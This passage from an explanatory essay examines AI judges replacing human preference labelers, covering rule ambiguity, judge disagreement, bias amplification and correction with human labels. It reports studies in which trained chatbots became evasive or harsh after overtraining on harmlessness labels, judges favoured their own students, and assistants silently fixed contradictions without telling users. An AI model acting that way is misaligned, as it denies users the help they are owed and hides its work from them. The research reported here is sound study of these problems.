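Real labelers fall in between. In *Consistency is Key*, people agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement between people could therefore have come from each person's own inconsistency, but some of it reflected lasting differences. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) found a similar gap in ratings of images, with a correlation of 0.79 between a person's repeated ratings and 0.67 between different people's.

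It is harder to tell which individual cases involve a real difference of opinion. *Consistency is Key* proposed that low agreement between annotators should indicate differing perspectives if they are individually consistent, and ambiguity or difficulty if they are not. The researchers checked this by having two experts classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts often disagreed with each other, and their categories didn't explain the agreement rates.

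Disagreement among AI judges only weakly predicts disagreement among people. In Kohli's study, the correlation between the two was 0.30. A developer who wants to preserve real differences of opinion can have several people label a sample of pairs, record who gave each label, and ask the same people to label the pairs again a few weeks later. If they still disagree, the developer can check whether they are reading an unclear rule in different ways. If they aren't, the developer can train on the split in their labels instead of the judge's single verdict.

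## Unclear rules and who can report them

A written rule doesn't always determine which answer a rater should choose. The painkiller rule, "choose the less harmful answer that still answers the question", doesn't specify whether a missing warning counts as harm. In some projects, a human labeler who noticed this gap could ask the person who wrote the rule. An AI judge that may reply only "A" or "B" has to choose one reading, and the developer can't tell from the label that the rule was unclear.

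### What labelers could do

Some projects let labelers ask questions. The people who rated answers for *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, could raise issues in a Slack channel throughout the project. They also discussed ambiguous cases, which helped them apply the same standards across languages. Usually only one person rated each answer, so one rater's misreading of the rules wouldn't have shown up as disagreement.

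Other projects let labelers decline to choose. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind asked people whether the chatbot Sparrow had broken a rule, and accepted "unsure" as an answer. Annotators for *The Causal News Corpus* (2022), a collection of news sentences labeled for cause and effect, could skip a sentence if they couldn't find a suitable label. After each round, they discussed the guidelines with the organizer and agreed on changes. The group rechecked earlier examples affected by major changes and amended 33 labels in all.

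In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues gave annotators an "I am not sure" option for every criterion and a comment box. Under the guidelines, annotators also had to reject a pair if the user's request was unclear or needed specialist knowledge, if checking the facts took more than 15 minutes, or if they didn't feel confident. They rejected 245 of the 2,450 pairs: 114 of 200 in Spanish, 97 of 200 in French, 26 of 200 in Norwegian, 8 of 1,250 in English, and none in Urdu, Hindi or Yoruba.

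All the non-English sets used translations of the same 20 requests, so the requests alone can't explain these differences. Annotators also had to reject any pair in which a chatbot refused, so some rejections had nothing to do with unclear wording. Annotators in some languages may also have rejected pairs more readily. The twelve AI judges couldn't reject a pair, because they could answer only A, B or tie.

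Flagging an unclear rule helps only if someone acts on the flag. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin et al., 2026) tested how well AI assistants clarify incomplete or contradictory scientific requests. An expert scored 80 of the conversations with the same rubric as the AI judge. In five practice cases, the expert's scores sometimes differed from the expected ones, so the team rewrote the rubric. During the main scoring, the expert flagged five more cases as ambiguous under the rubric, but the team kept the expert's best guesses and counted them like any other scores.

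Those flags may have deserved more attention, since the expert and the judge systematically differed only where the rubric was ambiguous. In one conversation, an assistant pointed out that the user's equation assumed no energy loss, although the process being modeled loses a lot of energy. The user then withdrew the equation. The expert credited the assistant for raising the contradiction, but GPT-5.2, used as an alternative judge, did not, apparently because the assistant's next question was about something else.

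*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) tested two ways for an expert to help crowdworkers write examples for a language-understanding dataset. In the first, the expert read the incoming work each week and updated the guidelines to fix gaps and biases. This improved the data and raised the average cost per example by 4.1%, from about 37 cents. The second added a Slack channel where workers could talk to the expert, which took another 8 to 10 hours of expert time a week and brought no measurable further benefit. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading the work and revising the guidelines, which a developer can still do after replacing the labelers.

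Reading the cases matters because people often don't know what a rule should say until they see an awkward example. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. Practitioners in the study needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but changed those criteria as they graded. A developer who writes a rule, hands it to a judge and reads none of the verdicts misses the examples that could show how the rule should change.

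*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) makes a related argument by comparing algorithms with officials who deal directly with the public, such as police officers and judges. An official who meets a new kind of case can rethink what the rule is for before deciding it, while an algorithm can at best be corrected after it has decided. This contrast fits classifiers trained on old labels better than it fits modern AI judges, which can reason about a rule's purpose while judging. But an AI judge's reasoning on one pair doesn't change the rule for the next pair unless the developer builds a way to pass it on.

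### Labelers often guessed too

Human labelers didn't always handle unclear instructions well, so it is easy to exaggerate what developers lost by replacing them. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes labelers who ranked answers to users asking about self-harm. Some favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues warn more generally that when instructions leave gaps, labelers may fall back on their own biases, and the trained model can become too cautious or judgmental. Fixing this often means paying for new labels.

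One replacement for human labelers breaks the safety policy into small statements, such as whether an answer contains an apology or judges the user. A language model checks each statement, and a formula combines the results into a reward. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. Small statements leave less room for interpretation, and a developer can edit one in minutes. But if nobody writes a statement about where the user lives, nothing directs the model to check for it, just as nothing directed the labelers to.

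Flawed instructions seem to be common. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found flaws such as ambiguous definitions or unaddressed edge cases in 77% of the human-evaluation guidelines it examined. Labelers don't always notice such flaws. All 11 PRIMEAPE annotators who replied to a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions were clear, but the French and Hindi annotators called ties on naturalness at such different rates that they probably applied the instructions differently. Asking labelers is therefore a weak test of whether a rule is clear.

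Even labelers who notice that a rule is unclear may have good reasons to stay quiet. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research by Zhang and others which found that managers often treated low agreement as worker error and rejected the work of large numbers of annotators without paying for it. A labeler in that position is better off guessing what the others will choose than reporting that the rule can be read two ways.

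In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on fieldwork at two image-labeling companies, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang found that annotators had similarly little say in the categories, which clients decided. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (2021) proposes grading annotation companies on how they handle annotators' questions and feedback. The highest grade goes to companies that build questions and replies into the labeling tool and pay annotators for the time they spend on feedback, and the lowest goes to companies that give annotators no way to ask questions.

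How much feedback a developer loses by switching to AI judges therefore depends on how the old project worked. If its records show that labelers raised 50 questions and the team changed 12 rules as a result, the AI pipeline needs another way to find unclear rules. The developer loses little if labelers worked alone, were paid per item, and never sent in a question.

### What a forced choice hides

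Suppose a prompt lets the judge answer "short", "long" or "unclear" for the painkiller pair, and the judge gives these answers probabilities of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50. If the developer removes "unclear" and the other two keep their proportions, their probabilities become 0.70 and 0.30. Another judge that has no doubt about the rule and moderately prefers the short answer could produce the same label, and the reward model can't distinguish the two cases.

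An unclear rule is even harder to notice when the judge's label is confident. A judge that counts missing warnings as harm may give the long answer 95%, but under the opposite reading it might give the short answer 95%. The 95% measures the judge's confidence in its choice under the reading it adopted, not its confidence in that reading. If several labelers had judged each pair, the two readings would at least have produced a split vote.

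"Unclear" also needs to be separate from "tie", which means that the answers come out equal under the rule. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad labels that can look alike in the data but need different repairs. Here they are with examples from the painkiller case:

| Source | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The labeler missed the sentence saying most adults can combine the drugs | Retrain the labeler or give feedback |
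| Ambiguity | The rule doesn't say whether a missing warning counts as harm | Rewrite the rule |
| Impossibility | The user doesn't say whether they take blood thinners | Add the information or drop the pair |
| Subjectivity | Labelers disagree about how much risk adults should weigh for themselves | Make the rule state whose view it applies |
| Identity | The task asks what patients prefer, and an AI judge answers it | Use the right raters |

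Adding an "unclear" option may not be enough, because language models tend to fill gaps without mentioning them. Somasekharan and colleagues measured this in five AI assistants told to look for missing information and contradictions. The assistants' final versions of the requests were often right, but some of the repairs never came up in the conversation. These silent repairs accounted for an average of 8.2 percentage points of the success rate on requests with missing information and 14.7 points on contradictory ones.

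In one case, the user asked for a steady temperature in a slab but supplied an equation in which temperature changes over time. The assistant asked about the slab's length and end temperatures, then dropped the time term without mentioning the contradiction. These models were assistants, so the figures don't carry over directly to judging. But they were allowed and instructed to ask questions, which most judges aren't.

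### Measuring ambiguity with a panel

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) suggest using disagreement between judges to identify unclear rules. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and turned each instruction for choosing between two responses into a requirement for a single response. For example, "Choose the response that most supports freedom" became, roughly, "your response must support freedom". Five open models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations met these requirements.

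The researchers measured disagreement with entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges that gave verdict y. With five judges and two possible verdicts, a unanimous panel scores 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the 1,000 conversations used for this step. Two of those rules drew dissent in more than 85% of the conversations. One required a response to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

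Those two figures probably overstate how ambiguous the original principles were. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality or the fate of humanity. If a user asks for a soup recipe, the judges have to decide whether a recipe that never mentions equality complies. The rewording created this problem. Under the original wording, a judge comparing two recipes would find that the principle favored neither.

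He and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one keeps the rule as written and gives every judge the same instruction on how to read it. They adapted 12 such instructions from the methods courts use to interpret statutes. A judge told to read the painkiller rule narrowly might count only harm caused by what an answer says, while one told to read it broadly would consider the rule's purpose and count missing warnings too. They tested the instructions on all 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the panel most. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no instruction on how to read it. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on others.

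He et al. argue that restricting the permitted readings can only lower entropy or leave it unchanged. That is true if only one reading remains and every judge follows it, but it can be false if several remain. If 10 of 12 readings favor the short answer, entropy is 0.65. Permitting only two readings, one for each answer, raises it to 1. A developer should therefore specify one reading instead of listing several acceptable ones.

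The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. For this, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, played all 12 interpreters by following each reading instruction in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version of the method, it wrote ten candidates per round, and a program kept the one with the lowest entropy on a set of disputed cases. In another, the researchers trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement between the readings and a penalty for changing too much of the text. Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the meaning, and the researchers selected revisions that most of them thought had not changed it substantially. These are the results on the 5,000 conversations, with the rules shortened:

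| Original: the response must... | Revised: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
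| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of the 12 readings differed from the other 11 in every conversation, the entropy would be 0.413. An entropy of 0.033 would mean this happened in about 8% of conversations.

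The top three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly doesn't promote it, so nearly every reading can agree that it complies. This is a sensible fix for a checklist, but it weakens the rule. A chatbot that responded with indifference when a user described cruelty would have broken the old version and might satisfy the new one. For the two rules about humanity, the entropy figures don't show whether the readings now agree that ordinary answers comply or that they fail. Either way, a rule provides little to train on if almost every answer gets the same verdict.

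He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings of a rule may not match what its author intended. "Choose the shorter answer" would bring disagreement over the painkiller pair close to zero but would be a terrible rule for medical advice. The rewriting experiment also did not use the five-model panel. It shows that one model's 12 prompted readings converged, but different models might still disagree.

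### When a split is worth keeping

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating this disagreement among judges as noise. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one without the debate people would normally have. They write that when judges disagree about what benefits humanity, reasonable people would too. Rewriting the rule until the judges agree hides a moral choice. The problem would remain even if every judge had agreed from the start, and it might be worse, because the agreement would look like proof that only one reading was correct.

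They also distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, and rewriting a rule may fix one without fixing the other. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague because even physical harm has no sharp boundary. If a developer defines harm in the painkiller rule as physical injury, the judge still has to decide how likely an injury must be before a missing warning counts as harmful.

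Their argument is conceptual, and their main example is weaker than it looks. They cite the 85% figure for "humanity's benefit" as a sign of moral disagreement, but much of it may come from applying the term to conversations where it isn't relevant, such as asking whether a soup recipe expresses a desire. The objection is stronger for terms that are relevant to the conversation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to an OpenAI rubric for political bias that relies on words such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions define differently.

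A developer still has to choose a reading, because training needs labels, and if the developer leaves "harmful" undefined, the judge's labels will define it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful, and He and colleagues accept that ambiguity sometimes reflects a legitimate trade-off. The remaining practical disagreement is about whether someone reads the split cases before the wording changes, and whether outsiders can see which reading was adopted and challenge it. For the painkiller rule, the developer could decide that missing warnings count as harm only when they would change what the user does, and publish that decision. It could also let a hospital and a general chatbot use different versions.

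### Getting the signal back

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation method from Dave Willner that treats inconsistency as useful information. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. Combined with the other methods above, this gives a procedure that a developer could use for preference labels:

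1. Add an "unclear" option next to "tie", and ask the judge to quote the words that caused the trouble and give both readings.
2. Write three or four paraphrases of the rule, check with people that they mean the same thing, and run the judge on each.
3. Run two or more other judges on the same pairs.
4. Send people every pair marked "unclear" and every pair with a split verdict, plus a random sample of the rest.
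5. Have the rule's owner decide whether to rewrite the rule, add a worked example, or leave the question open and record it as open.
6. Log each change with the case that prompted it, then rerun the judge on all the pairs it could affect.

AI judges have a clear advantage in the last step. The Causal News Corpus team had to find and discuss old examples by hand whenever its guidelines changed. Mikhailov and colleagues paid about $660 for 396,900 judge calls, or less than a fifth of a cent each. Their annotators earned about $25 an hour and took 12 minutes per pair, or about $5 per pair. At those prices, three judges with three paraphrases each would add less than two cents per pair, although the strongest judges cost more than the average.

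Judges can also disagree by chance or because one of them is too weak. Repeated runs of the same prompt will reveal chance disagreements. Nakamura and colleagues recommend dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

Rewriting the rules won't remove all ambiguity. For an average, such as the share of texts in a category, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. A developer could adapt the method to compare two chatbots. Suppose the judges disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 pairs of answers. People then review a random 500 pairs and find that either verdict is defensible for 120 of them, whereas the judges disagreed on only 70 of the 500. Each reviewed pair represents 20, so the estimate rises by 20 × (120 − 70) = 1,000, to 2,500 ambiguous pairs. If the new chatbot wins 4,500 of the other 7,500, its overall win rate is between 45%, if it loses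 every ambiguous pair, and 70%, if it wins them all. The range includes rates below 50%, so the test doesn't establish that the new chatbot is better overall, even though it won 60% of the clear pairs.

### Does the warning work?

The political science replication by Nakamura and colleagues gives the most direct test, because three people and 13 models applied the same written codebooks. The researchers used Gini impurity to measure how divided the models were. It equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models giving one of the two labels, so it is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three people agreed and 0.250 where they didn't. The other studies showed almost the same gap. For most models, small changes to the prompt also changed more verdicts on the texts that divided people than on the others, which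 supports using paraphrases.

The warning is real, but a developer with a small panel can easily miss it. If 2 of the 13 models dissent, the Gini impurity is 0.26, roughly the typical level of division on a contested text. Three models drawn at random from those 13 would all agree 58% of the time, and five would 36% of the time. A developer with three judges could therefore miss more than half of such texts. Kohli's weak correlation between disagreement among AI judges and disagreement among people also suggests that developers can miss contested texts if they rely on AI judges to disagree.

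Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a codebook helps. They took one for deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics and added clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models' agreement with the people reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

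Some of the human gain may have come from practice, since the three people had written the new codebook and were labeling the same 100 texts again. The models had no such advantage, and most of the recent ones improved too. The result covers only one codebook, but it shows that a rewrite can help both people and AI judges, which He and colleagues' experiment couldn't show.

Published model specifications also provide some evidence. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to 12 models. The responses diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. When the researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, requests with high divergence were 5 to 13 times as likely to produce frequent violations. Divergence was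 a good guide to gaps or contradictions in the document. But these were answers to users from models trained by different developers, so divergence could also reflect different company policies.

### What agreeing judges would still miss

All five models in He and colleagues' panel leaned toward broad readings on average. For a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, the broad reading dominated completely. If whoever wrote such a rule had meant it narrowly, the judges could all have been wrong and still agreed, with an entropy of zero. Shared errors like this limit any panel, and paraphrasing the rule doesn't help if the judges read every version the same way. Harvey and colleagues point out that human annotators also sometimes agree because they have misread an instruction in the same way.

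Gaps in a rule are harder to catch than ambiguous words. The labelers who favored the US hotline number apparently did so because the instructions hadn't led them to think about users abroad, not because they read a phrase differently. Several judges could easily make the same choice, since a phone number looks helpful, and none would have reason to mark the pair "unclear".

Many people may reject a rule even when it is clear. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had more than 1,000 people around the world rank possible answers to sensitive requests, then compared their rankings with what its Model Spec favored. The two mostly matched. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the differences and chose not to act on others. A panel of judges wouldn't have found those differences, because its task was to apply the Spec as written.

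In all these cases, the developer needs people to read some of the pairs the judges agreed on. The reviewers should include people from the countries and groups that will use the chatbot, and they should be able to write "the rule is wrong here" as well as choose an answer. Their pay shouldn't depend on matching the judges.

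## Training on AI verdicts and correcting them with human labels

A chatbot trained on slightly skewed labels can end up far more skewed than the labels were, whether people or AI judges supplied them. A developer can limit this by also having people label some of the response pairs, but just adding those labels to the AI ones does very little.

### How a slight lean grows

Suppose a judge compares many pairs in which a short and a long answer are equally good, and picks the long one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels will score long answers about 0.2 points higher, because ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely until the penalty for drifting from the starting model outweighs the gain in score. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, give the standard formula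 for where this ends:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally wrote long answers half the time, this is how often it would write them after full training:

| Penalty (β) | Labels favor long answers 52% of the time | Labels favor long answers 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
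| 0.5 | 54% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 98% |

If labelers would have picked the long answer 52% of the time, the judge favors it by only 3 points more than they do. At β = 0.1, the two chatbots would differ by 19 points. Real training usually stops before this limit, and real answers differ in quality as well as length, so the gap should grow less in practice.

The reward model also has to score answers unlike any that a rater compared. If it has learned to add 0.2 points for every 100 extra words, it will add a full point for 500 extra words and predict that people would prefer the longer answer 73% of the time, even though raters may never have compared answers that differed so much in length. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale", because it learned from the starting model's answers and the chatbot's answers have since changed. Their trained chatbots often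 added stray periods and spaces to the end of summaries, possibly because the reward model happened to score them well.

The bias could grow in a third way if the developer builds the next judge from the trained chatbot, since a chatbot that writes long answers may also prefer them as a judge. If its preference for long answers rose to 60%, another full round at β = 0.1 would raise their share from 88% to 99.8%.

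The evidence on this loop is thinner. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the chatbot started as the same model. After only one round of training, people preferred the trained chatbot's helpful replies to the original's 66% of the time. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, retrained a reward model five times without new human labels. The loop neither worsened nor repaired the labels, and the model's agreement with human labels rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% on conversations and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries.

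### Chatbots trained on each kind of label

Lee and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 chatbots on human labels and on labels from a much larger PaLM 2 judge, then had people rate their answers. The first four rows show how often people preferred the trained chatbot to the starting model. The last two rows show how often people rated the trained chatbot's answers harmless, compared with 64% for the starting model.

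| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful replies, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers | 88% | 76% |
| Harmless answers, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the AI-trained chatbot's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time.

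Much of the trained models' success on summaries came from writing longer ones. Training raised the average length from 132 characters to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human labels. When Lee and colleagues estimated win rates at equal length, both models lost more than half of their advantage over the starting model.

The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because the judge's instructions differed from those given to the Anthropic crowdworkers who supplied the human labels. For summaries, the judge's prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage much as instructions for human raters do. For harmlessness, the judge saw two worked examples, about embezzlement and ransomware, and then picked the more harmful of two answers. Some of the 12-point difference may therefore come from the examples. The measure also counts a flat refusal as harmless, so it doesn't show whether the AI-trained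 chatbot was still useful.

Lee and colleagues also chose which version of each chatbot to test. They took four high-scoring versions from different points in training, had a language model compare them with the starting model, and read roughly a dozen answers. This is sensible, but it would tend to screen out versions that training had already made worse.

A reward model's agreement with human labels was a poor predictor of how much people would like the resulting chatbot. Reward models trained on AI labels matched new human labels less often than those trained on human labels (by 5.1 points on summaries and 8.2 on helpful replies), yet people liked the resulting chatbots about equally. Separately, Lee and colleagues labeled the same summaries with a short prompt and with a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The reward model trained on the short prompt's labels matched human labels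 more often (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the chatbot trained with the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. A developer who compares only labels or reward models could therefore pick the wrong judge.

Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models. They used GPT-4o's labels and human labels to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared its answers with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts per task:

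| Training labels | Win rate on conversations | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human labels as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| AI labels, with 6–7% replaced at random by human ones | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI labels, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Xu and colleagues use cleaned labels as their human standard, and these clearly did better than AI labels on conversations. To clean the labels, they trained a reward model on the originals and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's scores, which was 25% of them for conversations and 20% for summaries. The original human labels beat AI labels by only 1.8 points on conversations and 0.2 on summaries, and each win rate could be off by about 1.5 points. The human labels in the last two rows were also cleaned. A developer who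 sent those pairs to real labelers would get noisier labels, so the gain from targeting would probably be smaller.

### When people prefer answers that are worse

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found that people can prefer a chatbot's answers more often while finding fewer of them acceptable. At Tencent, they trained a 13-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-3.5. Human evaluators then compared its answers to 240 Chinese prompts with the starting model's, and separately marked whether each answer was satisfactory:

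| Stage of training | Satisfactory answers | Preference over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 62.9% | 50% |
| Early | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Late | 54.6% | 54.4% |

Most of the extra wins came from better style and more detail in answers that were already acceptable. The added detail also introduced more mistakes. In one example, the user asked only for the next line of a classical poem, but the chatbot quoted the poem at length and then described it inaccurately.

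The cause was GPT-3.5's labels, which picked the better answer in 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for math and 48% for multiple-choice questions, about as good as a coin flip. GPT-3.5 tended to reward detail and style instead. Li, Xiao and colleagues fixed this without human preference labels by having the judge first check each final answer against a known solution. Accuracy rose to 80% on math and 82% on multiple choice, and the share of satisfactory answers rose to 65.0%.

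That final gain is five more prompts out of 240, so it could easily be due to chance. The fall from 151 satisfactory answers to 131 by the end of basic training is more convincing. However, GPT-3.5 was a weak judge, and Li, Xiao and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on human labels for comparison. Human labels might have caused some of the same decline, since human evaluators also preferred the more detailed answers.

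Anthropic's researchers saw a different kind of overtraining with Constitutional AI. After too much training on AI harmlessness labels, the chatbot could respond too harshly to harmful requests, or add stock reassurance to most of its replies to them, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The chatbot trained on human labels also seemed to get worse with more training, apparently by becoming more evasive.

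Developers should therefore save several versions during training and have people judge, for each one, which answer is better and whether the answer is good enough. A single preference score would not have shown the decline in Li, Xiao and colleagues' chatbot.

### When the judge grades its own student

Using the same AI judge to label the training data and to test the trained chatbot can hide what training did. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that favor their "students", which are chatbots trained on data from the judge itself or a related model.

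In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students. To compute the leakage score, they average a judge's win rate for its own student with another judge's win rate for the same student, then take the percentage by which the first rate exceeds that average. If a judge gives its own student 62% and the other judge gives that student 38%, the average is 50%, so the excess is 12 points, or 24% of the average.

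With Mistral 7B students, the judge pair of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%, which is about that large. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4%, but GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%. Qwen students showed the same pattern. The effect appeared only in pairs that included Gemini, and it may depend heavily on how much the two judges' styles differ.

Leakage was much weaker when the large models only supplied preference labels. GPT-4o and Gemini chose the better answer in each pair, the researchers trained the students on those choices with DPO, and the score fell to 5.2%. This figure is more relevant to replacing labelers, because the students see the judge's choices but none of its wording. However, it comes from one pair of judges and one round of training, and more rounds might raise it.

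Switching to a related judge reduces favoritism toward student models but may not remove it. When close relatives of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged students trained on those two models' answers, the favoritism score was 8.9%. With older relatives, it was 2.8%. Judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students, so a judge can favor a student without being able to recognize it.

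The safest way to test a trained chatbot is to have people judge its answers. If that costs too much, the developer should use an AI judge from a model family unrelated to the labeler's. Xu and colleagues, for example, labeled with GPT-4o and tested with Claude.

### Why mixing labels does so little

Pooling human and AI labels showed no sign of improving on human labels alone when Lee and colleagues tested it on summaries. They trained a reward model on both kinds of label, and people preferred the resulting chatbot to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a chatbot trained on human labels alone. The difference could be due to chance.

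Here is an invented example of why pooling fails. A judge labels 10,000 pairs in which one answer is at least twice as long as the other, and picks the longer one in 7,000. People then label 500 of those pairs, drawn at random:

| | Longer answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, all 10,000 pairs | 7,000 | 70% |
| Judge, the 500 sampled pairs | 360 | 72% |
| People, the same 500 pairs | 300 | 60% |

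If the developer replaces the judge's 500 labels with the human ones, the longer answer wins 7,000 − 360 + 300 = 6,940 pairs, or 69.4%, so nearly all of the judge's bias toward longer answers remains.

The same 500 labels are much more useful as a measurement. On the sampled pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time, a gap of 12 points. Subtracting those 12 points from the judge's 70% rate across all 10,000 pairs gives an estimate that people would have chosen the longer answer 58% of the time. This is slightly below the 60% in the sample because the sample happened to include a larger share of pairs in which the longer answer was attractive, as the judge's higher rate on the sample suggests.

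### Correcting the training objective

Xia and colleagues build this subtraction into training. A model's loss on a label is −ln of the probability that it gave to the labeled winner, so confident mistakes cost the most. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the AI labels. The corrected version lowers this instead:

corrected loss = AI loss on all pairs − (AI loss on the sample − human loss on the sample)

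Each term is an average. The part in brackets estimates how much the judge's errors have distorted the loss.

To see the effect, take a very simple model that gives the longer answer the same probability, p, in every pair. The weight on the longer answer is 0.70 − (0.72 − 0.60) = 0.58, so the corrected loss is:

−0.58 ln p − 0.42 ln(1 − p)

The corrected loss is lowest at p = 0.58, whereas the uncorrected loss is lowest at p = 0.70. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this shrinks the longer answer's advantage from 0.85 points to 0.32. A real model's output depends on much more than length, so the correction can also reduce a preference for flattery or lists if the sample contains enough pairs where the judge shows that preference. Xia and colleagues apply the method to DPO, but the loss for a reward model has the same form.

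The judge may lean by 12 points on these pairs and not at all on pairs of similar length, so the developer should measure its error separately for each type of case, such as pairs with large differences in length, medical questions, requests the chatbot might refuse, or answers from the judge's own model family. If people and the judge disagree as often as in the example, estimating the lean to within 4 points takes about 450 human labels per type.

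### How much the correction is worth

The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose that in the sample of 500 pairs, the judge chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one in 80, and the reverse happened in 20, so they disagreed on 20% of pairs. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone. With the 10,000 AI labels, the estimate is about as precise as one from 610 human labels alone. If the judge and people had disagreed on only 10% of pairs, it would be about as precise as one from 1,100.

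Correcting a poor judge's verdicts with human labels can give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. This happens if people choose each kind of answer about half the time and the judge disagrees with them on more than a quarter of pairs. Lee and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on about a third of the helpfulness pairs. The threshold applies to estimating a single average, and a chatbot may still benefit from the variety in a large set of AI labels. But the risk is a good reason to train one version on just the human labels and compare.

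Xia and colleagues didn't report that comparison. For most of their tests, they took correct labels, reversed 40% at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored 20% of the pairs to their correct labels. These are win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini with the chatbots at a low temperature:

| Training method | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels, no correction | 65.0% | 55.3% |
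| Mixed labels, corrected | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| All correct labels | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered most of the performance lost to the reversed labels. But random reversal is a poor imitation of a biased judge, because it weakens every preference without favoring long or flattering answers. Reversing 40% of the labels turns a 90% preference into 58%. At that rate, training on the correct 20% alone might have worked just as well.

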